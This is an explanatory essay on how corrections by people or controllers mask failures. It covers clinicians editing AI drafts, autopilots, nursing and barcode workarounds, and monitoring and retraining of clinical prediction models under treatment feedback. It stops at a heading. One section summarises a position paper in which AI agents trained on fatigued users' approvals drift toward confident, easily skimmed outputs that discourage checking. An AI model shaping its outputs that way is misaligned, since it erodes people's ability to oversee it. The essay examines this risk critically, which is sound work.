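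The clinic therefore also needs to audit accepted items by having someone else carefully check a random sample of the drafts that clinicians sent unchanged. The sample has to be fairly large because errors in accepted drafts are rare. The auditor can miss some errors without much effect on the estimated machine error rate. If clinicians corrected 90 errors in 1,000 drafts and the auditor detects only eight out of every ten that got through, the estimate comes to 9.8% instead of 10%. The estimated residual error rate, however, would be a fifth too low.

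So far this assumes that every correction is an improvement. Clinicians can also make a *false correction*, which turns a right draft into a wrong reply. If they do this to a share *f* of the right drafts, the formula becomes

*r* = *e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

With 50 wrong drafts and a false-correction rate of 1%, the clinicians add about ten wrong replies to the ten they missed. The number they add hardly falls as the machine improves. Suppose the tool gets only five drafts in 1,000 wrong and clinicians catch four of them. At the same 1% rate, they would introduce about ten new errors, so patients would be better off if the clinic sent the drafts unreviewed. The 1% rate is invented, but the example shows why a clinic should not assume that review always helps.

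Because many edits are not corrections, the number of edited drafts overstates the number of errors. An auditor can account for this by checking the machine's original drafts in samples of both edited and accepted items. Suppose clinicians edit 140 drafts and send 860 unchanged, and the auditor estimates that the original was wrong in 64% of the first group and 1.2% of the second. The machine then made about 90 + 10 = 100 errors. Comparing the edited replies with the originals would also reveal the false corrections. Both checks require the clinic to keep the original drafts.

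### A thermostat and a leaking window

The same thing happens in *feedback control*, where a controller, such as a thermostat, measures a result and adjusts its own action to keep that result on target. Suppose a house loses 200 watts of heat for every degree of difference between inside and outside. To keep it at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, the boiler must supply 3,000 watts. A window then starts to leak, and the loss rises to 300 watts per degree. The thermostat runs the boiler for longer, until it supplies 4,500 watts on average. The room stays at 20 °C, so the leak can be detected from the higher fuel bill but not from the room temperature.

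If the boiler can supply at most 6,000 watts, then before the leak it could hold the room at 20 °C until the temperature outside fell to −10 °C. With the leak, it can do so only down to 0 °C. On a night of −5 °C the room cools to 15 °C, and the owner may well think the boiler has just broken.

This is what Bainbridge meant by automatic control camouflaging a failure. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) gives the general rule that feedback weakens a fault's effect on a system, making the fault harder to detect. In the paper's experiment, however, detectors that also received the controller's signal detected all three introduced faults.

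Tests on the heating and cooling equipment of large buildings show how correction can hide a fault and how the fault can be detected. In *Results from Simulation and Laboratory Testing of Air Handling Unit*, Castro, Schein and colleagues (2003) simulated a temperature sensor that drifted over two winter weeks until it read 4 °C too high. To bring the reading back to its target, the control system opened a damper (an adjustable flap) further and let in more cold air. The reading could stay on target while the supplied air actually became too cold, but the damper's control signal revealed the fault. Similarly, if a clinician corrected drafts to match an outdated guideline, the replies would agree with the guideline and still be wrong.

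Castro and colleagues also gave a real unit in Iowa a fixed sensor error of 2.8 °C and ran an identical, fault-free unit beside it. Early in the day, the outdoor air was so cold that a little extra of it was enough to compensate, and the two dampers behaved almost identically. The difference became clear only in the afternoon, when it was warmer outside. The amount of correction can therefore also be a poor sign of a fault when conditions make the fault easy to offset. The diagnostic tools the researchers tested found many kinds of fault, but missed some because the control system masked them or because commercial equipment lacked the necessary sensors.

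Some faults may not be worth finding. In related tests by NIST, the US standards institute where most of Castro's group worked, an outdoor air damper that leaked or stuck open had almost no measurable effect on how the system ran.

Economists call a statistical version of this problem Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), Friedman assessed how well the US central bank had kept prices stable. If a thermostat works perfectly, the boiler burns more fuel on some days than others but the temperature never changes. Fuel use and temperature are then uncorrelated, and a careless analyst could conclude that burning fuel does not heat the house. A clinic's manager could make the same mistake after seeing that months with 40 corrections and months with 90 both end with ten wrong replies. If the manager decided that corrections make no difference and stopped them, 100 wrong replies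 would go out.

### China Airlines Flight 006

A machine can also hide a fault from a person by correcting for it. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on autopilot at 41,000 feet. The outer engine on the right stopped responding properly to the throttle and lost all power about a minute and a half later. The engines on the left pushed harder than those on the right, which tended to turn and roll the plane to the right.

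Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not. Instead, it turned the control wheel, which moves surfaces on the wings, to the left, and it could turn it no further than 22.9°. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses data from the flight data recorder to reconstruct what happened next.

| Time | Control wheel | Angle of the wings |
|---|---|---|
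| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at or near the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

Over more than a minute, the correction grew from 7° to its limit while the angle of the wings barely changed. The plane's heading changed by only about 4° in almost three minutes. Apart from the falling airspeed, the position of the control wheel was the only sign in the cockpit that control was getting worse. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly look at it.

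The captain was watching the airspeed, and at 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The control wheel returned to the centre within a few seconds. The plane rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, where the crew became disoriented and thought their instruments had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, less than two and a half minutes after disconnecting the autopilot. Two people were seriously injured.

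The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but this explains only part of the accident. For about 50 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, an instrument next to the airspeed indicator showed the plane rolling to the right, and he did not notice. The NTSB therefore gave the probable cause as his preoccupation with the engine trouble and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The procedure in his training manual was also to apply rudder and disconnect the autopilot when an engine failed. Crews on two earlier flights had lost power from the same engine and recovered without trouble, so a dive is not inevitable when an autopilot compensates for lost engine power.

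The wheel's angle is like the clinic's count of corrections. Anyone who looks can see these figures, and both rise while the result stays steady. A clinic has months to check its count, whereas the captain had about a minute between losing the engine and the autopilot reaching its limit.

### Nurses who fix problems themselves

A study of hospitals offers evidence that people's fixes hide failures from managers. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed 26 nurses for a total of 239 hours at nine hospitals, most of them chosen for their excellent nursing, and interviewed 12 nurses. They recorded 194 failures, or between six and seven for every eight hours of work. Of these, 28 were errors, such as preparing a patient for a procedure the patient did not need. The other 166 were problems that got in the way of a task, such as missing medicines or broken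 equipment.

In 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. For example, one nurse who ran out of clean linen on a night shift took several sets from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but whoever supplied the linen did not hear about the shortage, and the other unit may have run short later. Only 7% of responses drew any attention to the cause, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted just mentioning the problem to the department responsible. About 12 of the 166 problems therefore had a chance of reaching someone who could prevent a recurrence.

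According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), the most experienced nurses were especially good at working around problems quickly, so a hospital's best staff may hide the most problems. Nurses also had little reason to report problems. Seven of nine nurses interviewed said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone. Tucker and Edmondson therefore argue that, for learning, an ideal employee is a "noisy complainer" who fixes the problem and also tells the manager and the supply department.

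The fixes took an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift. Nine out of ten nurses whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late to finish, working an average of 45 extra minutes without pay. Tucker and Edmondson call the resulting balance "illusory", because the extra work gradually exhausts people and some of them leave. This lowers the limit on corrections described in the earlier example, just when the hospital needs a higher one.

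This study supports only one step of the argument, by showing that skilled people fixed failures without telling anyone. The failures were mostly in supplies and communication, not in an automated system, and the researchers did not measure whether they were becoming more common. They also observed the failures from the nurses' side and did not test what managers knew. More than a third of the observation took place in a single unit of one small hospital, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

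### Barcodes on doorjambs

Hospital barcode systems for giving medicines are closer to the clinic's drafting tool. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband. The computer compares them with the doctor's order and raises an alert if anything doesn't match. If a scan fails or the nurse disagrees with an alert, the nurse can override the system and record a reason.

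Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They observed and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings, took part in a formal analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of 307,698 medicine administrations and for 4.2% of patient identifications.

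Workarounds usually got patients their medicine despite problems such as a flat battery, a torn barcode or a computer cart too big for the room, but they could also disable the safety check. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts, doorjambs or belt rings and scanned those instead of the wristbands. The computer would presumably record these scans as normal identifications, even though nobody had checked the patient's identity.

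Koppel and colleagues list override records as evidence for only three of the 15 types of workaround. They discovered the others by watching people or talking to them. A hospital that relied on its override rate would therefore have missed most of the ways its staff made up for the system's faults.

The records are also easy to misread. For roughly three-quarters of the medicine overrides, staff gave the reason that the barcode would not scan, but did not say whether the label, the scanner or something else was to blame. Readers can learn a lot about the equipment from these overrides, but very little about whether the computer's alerts were right. Koppel and colleagues warn that the reasons are only the staff's own explanations and do not measure how often each cause occurs. They also did not measure harm to patients, so the study cannot show which workarounds were dangerous.

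Two of their findings count against treating this as simply a hidden failure. First, the workarounds were "neither rare nor secret". Committees discussed them, and the manufacturers knew of many. Managers can know that people are compensating for a system without knowing how much, or what would happen if they stopped. Second, the system was useful. Over a later year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change what they were about to do, such as by switching to the right medicine.

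The nurses also knew that someone was watching, which probably made them follow the rules more closely than usual. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* describes Dutch research from 2014–2016 that used disguised observation in four hospitals, which should reduce this effect. Workarounds have persisted as the technology has matured. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, finds that poor fit with clinical work, interruptions and incomplete records can still easily undermine the benefits of scanning.

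### What the usual measures would show

Most clinics would watch outcomes, complaints, user satisfaction and perhaps the acceptance rate, the share of drafts that clinicians send unchanged. Here is how some of these measures would look in five different months, again assuming 1,000 drafts and one complaint for every ten wrong replies.

| What happened | Wrong drafts | Edited drafts | Acceptance rate | Wrong replies sent | Complaints |
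|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 40 | 96% | 10 | 1 |
| Model worse, clinicians make up for it | 100 | 90 | 91% | 10 | 1 |
| Model worse, clinicians correct no more than before | 100 | 40 | 96% | 60 | 6 |
| Model unchanged, clinicians check less | 50 | 10 | 99% | 40 | 4 |
| Model unchanged, clinicians also reword 50 good drafts | 50 | 90 | 91% | 10 | 1 |

Outcomes and complaints stay flat in the second month, even though the model has become twice as bad, because they measure the clinicians and the model together. They are still worth tracking, since they change when the clinicians fail to keep up with the corrections. Complaints also arrive late and don't cover every problem.

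The acceptance rate is more misleading. It is highest when the clinicians have largely stopped checking, so a manager who used it to measure quality would think this was the tool's best month. It doesn't change in the third month, when the number of wrong replies increases sixfold.

Patients judge the replies they receive, so their satisfaction would probably stay flat for as long as the clinicians compensate. The clinicians' satisfaction could rise or fall, because extra corrections are tedious but the nurses who worked round problems found it rewarding. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that the machine is working well. Tucker and Edmondson argue that when managers hear nothing about failures, the more likely reason is that the managers are absent or unreceptive. One nurse told them she had stopped offering ideas because nobody asked for them.

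When clinicians make up for a worse model, the number of edits and overrides is the only usual measure that clearly changes. At four minutes per correction, the time they spend correcting rises from 160 to 360 minutes a month, but a busy clinic could easily miss that increase in its total workload. This extra time goes unrecorded, as does the extra prompting users do to offset a weaker model.

Rising overrides do not necessarily mean the machine has become worse. In the fifth month, the clinicians edit as many drafts as in the second, although the model hasn't changed. They might have lost trust in the tool after a colleague's bad experience, or a new manager might prefer a warmer tone. Equipment can also be the cause, as it often was with the barcodes.

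An auditor can find out whether users are making edits out of distrust by judging the original drafts behind a sample of edits. In the second month, all 90 edits corrected a real error. In the fifth, only 40 of 90 did. An auditor who only counted edits could not tell the two months apart.

Harder cases are more difficult to rule out as an explanation, because they do make the original drafts worse. In the earlier example, the tool got 10% of drafts about medicines wrong and 2% of the others. If clinicians request a draft for every message and the share about medicines rises from 40% to 70%, the machine error rate rises from 5.2% to 7.6% with the same model. Comparing error rates separately for each type of message would show no change. This comparison works less well if the messages within a type also become harder, for example because patients ask about more complicated combinations of drugs.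 In that case, the clinic could run a fixed set of old messages through the current model and compare the drafts with the ones it produced before.

Even when harder cases fully explain the increase in errors, the clinic cannot ignore it. The extra errors use up the time clinicians have for corrections as quickly as errors from a worse model would, although asking the supplier to restore the old model would not help.

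## Monitoring and retraining on data that users have already changed

An auditor at the drafting clinic can read an original draft and judge whether it was wrong, even if the clinician later changed it. Software that predicts what will happen to a patient is harder to audit. If the prediction leads a clinician to treat the patient, the treatment may prevent the predicted event, and nobody can see what would have happened without it.

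### Correct warnings that look like false alarms

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts which patients will develop a serious infection. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 200 as high risk. If nobody acted on the warnings, 100 of the 200 would develop the infection, and so would 40 of the other 800. Now suppose clinicians treat every flagged patient and nobody else, and treatment prevents 80% of infections. The last two rows of the table show a worse model, which also flags 200 patients, but only 60 of them are among the 140 who would develop the infection without treatment.

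| Model and response | Infections among the 200 flagged | Infections among the 800 others | Share of warnings followed by infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, nobody acts | 100 | 40 | 50% |
| Good model, clinicians treat | 20 | 40 | 10% |
| Worse model, nobody acts | 60 | 80 | 30% |
| Worse model, clinicians treat | 12 | 80 | 6% |

When clinicians act on the good model's warnings, the hospital has 60 infections instead of 140, but 180 of the 200 warnings now look like false alarms. Of those 180 warnings, 80 were correct, and clinicians prevented the infections. Judged only by its warnings, the good model therefore looks worse than the bad model, which clinicians ignore.

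Treatment also makes a real decline harder to see. The worse model would produce 40 fewer correct warnings if nobody were treated, but with treatment, infections among flagged patients fall from 20 to 12, which could easily be chance. The rise from 40 to 80 among the other patients is clearer, but an outbreak could also cause that, and in practice clinicians would treat some patients the model didn't flag.

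### Watching only the untreated patients

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examine an obvious remedy, which is to monitor the model only on patients who received standard care, because treatment has not altered their outcomes. But the model rated most of these patients as low risk, so its overall accuracy among them differs from its accuracy among all patients.

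The good model from the example shows how large the difference can be. A prediction counts as right if a flagged patient develops the infection or an unflagged one does not. We assume clinicians choose at random which flagged patients to treat.

| Share of flagged patients treated | Patients left untreated | Accuracy among the untreated | Infection rate among untreated flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
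| None | 1,000 | 86% | 50% |
| Half | 900 | 90% | 50% |
| Nine in ten | 820 | 94% | 50% |

Accuracy seems to improve as clinicians come to trust the model, although the model does not change. The infection rate in the last column, which stays at 50%, measures *conditional performance*, meaning how often the event happens to patients who received a particular prediction. Feng and colleagues prove that an analyst can detect changes in conditional performance from untreated patients alone if at least one of two conditions holds.

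One condition is no unmeasured confounding. Among patients with the same prediction and the same values of any other factors the analyst accounts for, the clinician's decision to treat must be unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This holds if clinicians choose whom to treat at random, but not if they choose the patients who look pale and confused and the record leaves out how patients look. The untreated flagged patients would then be healthier than flagged patients in general, and perhaps only 40% of them would develop the infection instead of 50%.

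The other condition allows a gap like this, as long as it stays the same over time at each level of predicted risk. If the rate among untreated flagged patients later falls from 40% to 30%, the rate for all flagged patients must have fallen from 50% to 40%. The analyst underestimates both rates by 10 percentage points but still gets the change right. Because the gap cancels out only by subtraction, the analyst must measure the change in percentage points, not as a ratio or a change in odds.

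Growing trust in the model does not by itself break either condition, but a change in how much weight clinicians give to signs outside the record could, and such a change seems quite likely over several years. Feng and colleagues mention a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where clinicians' willingness to engage with the alerts depended on their earlier experience with them.

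### How the chart raises an alarm

Feng and colleagues detect changes by adapting the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from industrial quality control. Each untreated patient adds a score to a running total. In its simplest form, the score is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) minus the expected risk. A patient with an expected risk of 20% adds 0.8 if the event happens and subtracts 0.2 if it does not. If the true risk is still 20%, these scores average zero. If it has risen to 30%, they average 0.1, so the total climbs by about 10 over 100 patients. Chance alone would typically move it by about 4 in either direction.

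A change could begin at any time, so the method computes a total from every possible starting point and plots the largest, for drift in either direction. This prevents a long good record from diluting a recent decline. An alarm sounds when the plotted value crosses a limit. To set the limit, the software generates many artificial sets of outcomes for the same patients, assuming nothing has changed, and finds the level that only a chosen share of them, such as 10%, would ever cross. It recalculates the limit as patients arrive, because the mix of untreated patients shifts and the model's starting performance is an estimate. In simulations, false alarms were too common when that estimate came from few patients, but approached the chosen rate as the number grew.

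### When trust delays the alarm

Feng and colleagues also simulated three kinds of clinician. The first ignored the prediction when deciding whom to treat. The second treated patients at a rate equal to their predicted risk, such as 30% of those with a predicted risk of 30%. The third over-trusted the prediction, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it.

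When patients' true risks changed at both the high and low ends of the scale, over-trust made little difference to the time before an alarm and may even have shortened it. When the change was concentrated among high-risk patients, over-trust delayed the alarm substantially, because clinicians were treating almost all the patients whose risk had changed, which removed them from the data. So over-trust hides a decline when the model goes wrong mainly for the patients it flags. For such cases, Feng and colleagues suggest collecting extra information, for instance by withholding predictions from clinicians for some randomly chosen patients, where this is ethical.

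Another simulation resembles users compensating for a fault. At the moment the model's performance changed, clinicians also began to rely more on a risk factor outside the record, which made the change look smaller in the data. The chance of detecting the change fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this timing unlikely, because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model had changed. That may be too optimistic, because clinicians who noticed a few odd predictions could start trusting their own judgement more within weeks. Detection also became less likely, though by a smaller amount, when clinicians changed treatment after the model's performance had changed.

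Retraining the model during monitoring also delayed alarms. After a large change in patients' risks, the median alarm came 80 patients later than with a fixed model. After a small change, retraining often repaired the model before enough evidence had built up for an alarm, and the chart raised one in fewer than half of the runs. The absence of an alarm can therefore mean that retraining is working, provided the data used for it are sound.

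### Nausea after surgery

Feng and colleagues then applied the chart to records of 2,434 patients from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea or vomiting after surgery, and counted patients as having had extra care if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. They kept the model fixed and began monitoring in mid-December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, and its shape suggested that the change had started in May.

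Several changes during the COVID-19 pandemic could explain the alarm. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' general health. The chart cannot show which of these was responsible, so a hospital would still need people to investigate. The hospital would also have learned of the problem only after around half a year. The researchers had set the limit to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm, so the alarm alone is only moderate evidence of a real change, though its timing makes one plausible.

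A second version of the model, retrained after every ten patients, triggered no alarm. Its AUC recovered from 0.59 to 0.63. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) However, monitoring of this version began only in October 2020, after the apparent change, so the two versions were not tested under the same conditions. The hospital had also never used the model to guide treatment. The case shows that the chart can work on real records, but not how well it works when clinicians respond to the predictions.

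### Choosing what to monitor

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from an overlapping group, examines which measure of performance a hospital should follow. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. A clinician who sees a high risk can book a follow-up appointment within five days of discharge. If the appointments help, a smaller share of high-risk predictions come true. The share of low-risk predictions that come true rises, because patients without an appointment tend to be those at lowest risk.

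The paper compares three standards for the model:

- Its high-risk and low-risk predictions should come true often enough on average.
- They should come true often enough within each of several chosen groups of patients.
- Its predicted risks should not be too extreme for any group. For example, it should not give a risk of 90% to patients whose true risk is 70%.

The averages are the easiest to explain to a hospital board but the hardest to correct for treatment. If only one high-risk patient in ten goes without an appointment, the analyst has to count that patient ten times to represent the others, so a few unusual patients can swing the result. If every high-risk patient gets an appointment, the analyst has no untreated patients to count. This problem tends to grow as the model becomes more accurate, because clinicians have more reason to follow it. Checking for extreme predictions avoids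 this weighting, but with ordinary hospital data it still assumes no unmeasured confounding.

In 12 simulated scenarios, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect a decline among the methods that allowed for treatment. However, its alarms may come from a very small group, or from a model that was badly calibrated from the start. A naive chart, which ignored the effect of treatment, was the fastest method when the decline affected every patient, but among the slowest in other scenarios. Its speed was partly due to an earlier drop in the figures, when the hospital started using the model, rather than to the decline itself.

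Randomly assigning appointments sped up detection when the decline concerned patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the decline concerned patients without one, because ordinary practice already supplied more data on those patients. For this example, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues consider it reasonable to check for extreme predictions using data from ordinary practice, so the hospital would not have to experiment on its patients.

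### Giving out predictions at random

A hospital may not know whether its predictions affect outcomes. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose an experiment to test this while a team is still collecting data, before anyone trains or deploys a model. For each case, a coin toss decides whether the prediction is "high risk" or "low risk". The two groups are then alike on average, so a significant difference between their outcomes can be attributed to the predictions. Comparing the patients a working model flags with the rest would not isolate this effect, because the model flags people who were already more likely to fall ill.

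They also derive how many cases the test needs. If the event happens at rate *a* in one group and rate *b* in the other, the number per group is

*N* = 3.841 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

where 3.841 is the value a chi-squared test must reach for significance at the 5% level. With rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the top of the fraction is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the bottom is 0.02, so *N* is 3.841 × 37.5, or about 145 cases per group. At that size an average result only just reaches significance, so the experiment would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly 290 per group by the usual calculation. Small effects need far more cases. For rates of 0.20 and 0.21, the formula gives about 12,500 per group, still at roughly even odds.

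Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. The test found an effect of position on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. A position on a web page is not really a prediction, so this checks the statistical method more than the idea behind it. The test can also miss an effect that goes in opposite directions for different people. If warnings help half the patients and harm the other half equally, the group that gets warnings will look the same as the group that doesn't.

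Random labels raise an ethical problem in a hospital. If an experiment had 580 patients, of whom 116 were truly at high risk, the coin toss would label about 58 of those 116 as low risk, and clinicians who believed the label might not treat them. If the clinicians knew the labels were random, they would ignore them, and the experiment would reveal nothing about real predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that where the effects are subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to use such a model at all unless another method can detect the effects. Withholding the prediction from a random group seems much easier to defend, because those patients still get the clinician's ordinary judgement. It also tests whether patients do better when clinicians see the predictions, which is more useful for most hospitals to know.

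### Retraining on influenced records

When a model's performance declines, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent data. But if clinicians have acted on its predictions, the recent data include the effects of those actions. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of flu vaccination. A first model predicts a high risk of flu, which leads to widespread vaccination. A second model, trained on the vaccinated population, predicts a low risk, which makes vaccination seem unnecessary.

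Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and clinicians treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The hospital replaces the model each year with one trained only on the previous year's results.

| Model | Predicted risk | Do clinicians treat? | Risk in that year's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | Yes | 10% |
| Second | 10% | No | 50% |
| Third | 50% | Yes | 10% |
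| Fourth | 10% | No | 50% |

Each model describes the previous year's records perfectly and is wrong about its own year. Patients go without treatment every second year.

The pattern differs when clinicians respond more gradually. Suppose they treat more intensively as the predicted risk rises, so that a prediction of 50% leads them to cut risk by 40%, and a prediction of 25% leads them to cut it by 20%. Successive models then predict 50%, 30%, 38% and 35%, and settle near 36%. That figure is correct for patients who receive the treatment that a 36% prediction prompts. As Liley and colleagues put it, the model now predicts its own effect. A doctor who read 36% as the risk without treatment would underestimate that risk, which is still 50%.

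Liley and colleagues prove that the pattern depends on how strongly clinicians respond to the predictions. The predictions swing between two values if, near the point where they would settle, raising the prediction by one percentage point lowers the resulting risk by a point or more. With weaker responses, they settle. The proof assumes that each model fits its data perfectly and ignores all earlier years. Training on all past years would probably damp the swings, although the treated patients would still bias the result. They also show that a better fitting method can produce a model that performs worse in use, so a hospital might reject an update that is really an improvement. Their proposed solutions include modelling the treatment explicitly and keeping a group of patients whose care the predictions do not influence.

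When a correct warning leads to treatment that works, the predicted harm doesn't happen and the warning looks wrong. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, study the reverse, where a wrong prediction causes the outcome it predicted. For example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die, so the doctor gives pain relief instead of trying to cure the patient, and the patient dies. The record then shows a correct prediction, and the next version of the model learns from it.

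They simulated this with the records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays, in which about 10% of patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it, they changed the patient's outcome in the new training data from survival to death. The model started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that it predicted death for 20% of the patients who survived. When clinicians always trusted it, this rate rose with each update. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem with one common type of model, whose AUC stayed stable. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, and this model still ranked them in much the same order while predicting death for more and more of them.

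Regularly updated models did worse than one left unchanged since 1997 when their predictions influenced the records used for retraining, although they did better without this feedback. Retraining only on the most recent year, which helps when hospital practice changes, was among the worst choices because a larger share of those records contained the model's own mistakes. The false positive rate rose much more slowly when clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement. Removing all patients with a predicted death from the new training data also worked well, but removing only those with low-confidence predictions did worse than removing patients at random.

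Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, which seems right. In their simulation, the patient always dies when the doctor trusts a wrong prediction, which must be far too pessimistic for most predictions. The result is better evidence of how the problem would develop than of how often it occurs. In a follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) report that a range of learning techniques could not cope with this kind of corruption, because the false labels follow the model's own errors rather than occurring at random.

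The effects can also spread from one model to another. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* summarises a study from Mount Sinai in New York in which retraining could improve performance at first and then worsen it. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that sepsis would have caused. A team that later builds a model to predict death will train it on records that the sepsis model has affected, perhaps without knowing that the hospital used one.

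### Tired approvals as a training signal

Developers of language models also train them on people's reactions, such as ratings and approvals. At the drafting clinic, a supplier might treat every draft that a clinician sent unchanged as a good example. In the earlier example, 10 of the 960 drafts that clinicians accepted were wrong. When they checked less, 40 of 990 were wrong, so the share of wrong drafts among the supplier's "good" examples would rise from about 1% to about 4%.

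Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that training AI agents on user approvals could create a feedback loop. Agents often ask users to approve their plans, and users who face many such requests stop reading them closely. If developers count these approvals as successes, training will favour whatever a tired person is likely to approve, such as a confident summary or an oversimplified plan that is easy to skim. Such outputs give the next user even less reason to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, because training rewards approval whether or not the user has checked the plan.

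A position paper makes this argument, but it calls the loop "potential" and does not test it. Some evidence supports parts of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, and other research in which people gave good ratings to conversations that had made their beliefs less accurate. The programmers felt confident while missing silent defects, which also suggests that approval can be a poor sign of quality. None of this shows that training on approvals from tired reviewers makes an agent harder to check. To test that directly, researchers could train copies of one model on approvals from either rested or tired reviewers, then compare how many errors each copy makes and how many of them fresh reviewers catch.

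The simulations by Adam and colleagues come closest here to a test, since they also turn people's acceptance of wrong outputs into training data, and the model deteriorates. But they involve predictions of death and assume how much clinicians trust the model, so they don't show whether an agent would learn to write in ways that discourage checking. The loop's strength would also depend on how much developers rely on approvals. Code that must pass automatic tests, for example, provides a training signal that fatigue doesn't affect, although the silent defects passed such tests too. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers can use people's preferences in training if they check the approvals against independent measures of how well people oversee the system.

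### What the US regulator asked

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance that, according to Healthcare Dive, recommended that developers have a plan for monitoring AI medical devices once they are on the market. In September it asked the public how people measure the performance of such devices in practice. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

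The request's six sets of questions cover performance measures, monitoring methods, data sources, what should trigger a closer look, how people interact with the device, and other lessons such as barriers to monitoring. One question is how usage patterns and user interactions affect a device's performance over time, and another is how organisations balance expert review against automated monitoring. The FDA was particularly interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use, which leaves out much of the work on treated outcomes, as that work is mostly proofs and simulations. The comment period ended on 1 December 2025. The document was for discussion only and did not propose or change any policy.

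None of the questions is directly about how to judge a device whose warnings change the outcomes. The agency is clearly aware of the problem, because several of its scientists co-authored both papers on monitoring by Feng's group. The closest question on retraining is about what has worked best when developers use patients' outcomes and users' comments to update a model. A hospital answering it would need to say how it separates outcomes the device predicted from outcomes the device changed.

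## Declines in deployed AI models that tests missed

Most of the research on monitoring uses simulated declines, but the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of real ones in products with millions of users. In most of these cases, the companies received many complaints while their own tests showed little or nothing wrong. This suggests that users do not always make up for a worse model without saying anything.

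### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that made some responses from its Claude language models worse that summer.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Nonsense characters in responses | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
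| Software dropped the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 4–12 September |

Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. From 5 August, some ordinary requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse responses. On 29 August, a routine change to how servers shared the load sent many more requests there, and the problem peaked two days later. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

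A fault can reach that many people even if it affects few requests. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of getting a poor response, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of getting at least one. In practice, a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of poor responses while others noticed nothing.

The second fault, a wrong setting, caused more obvious errors. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or code might contain a syntax error.

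### How the model and an old workaround hid the faults

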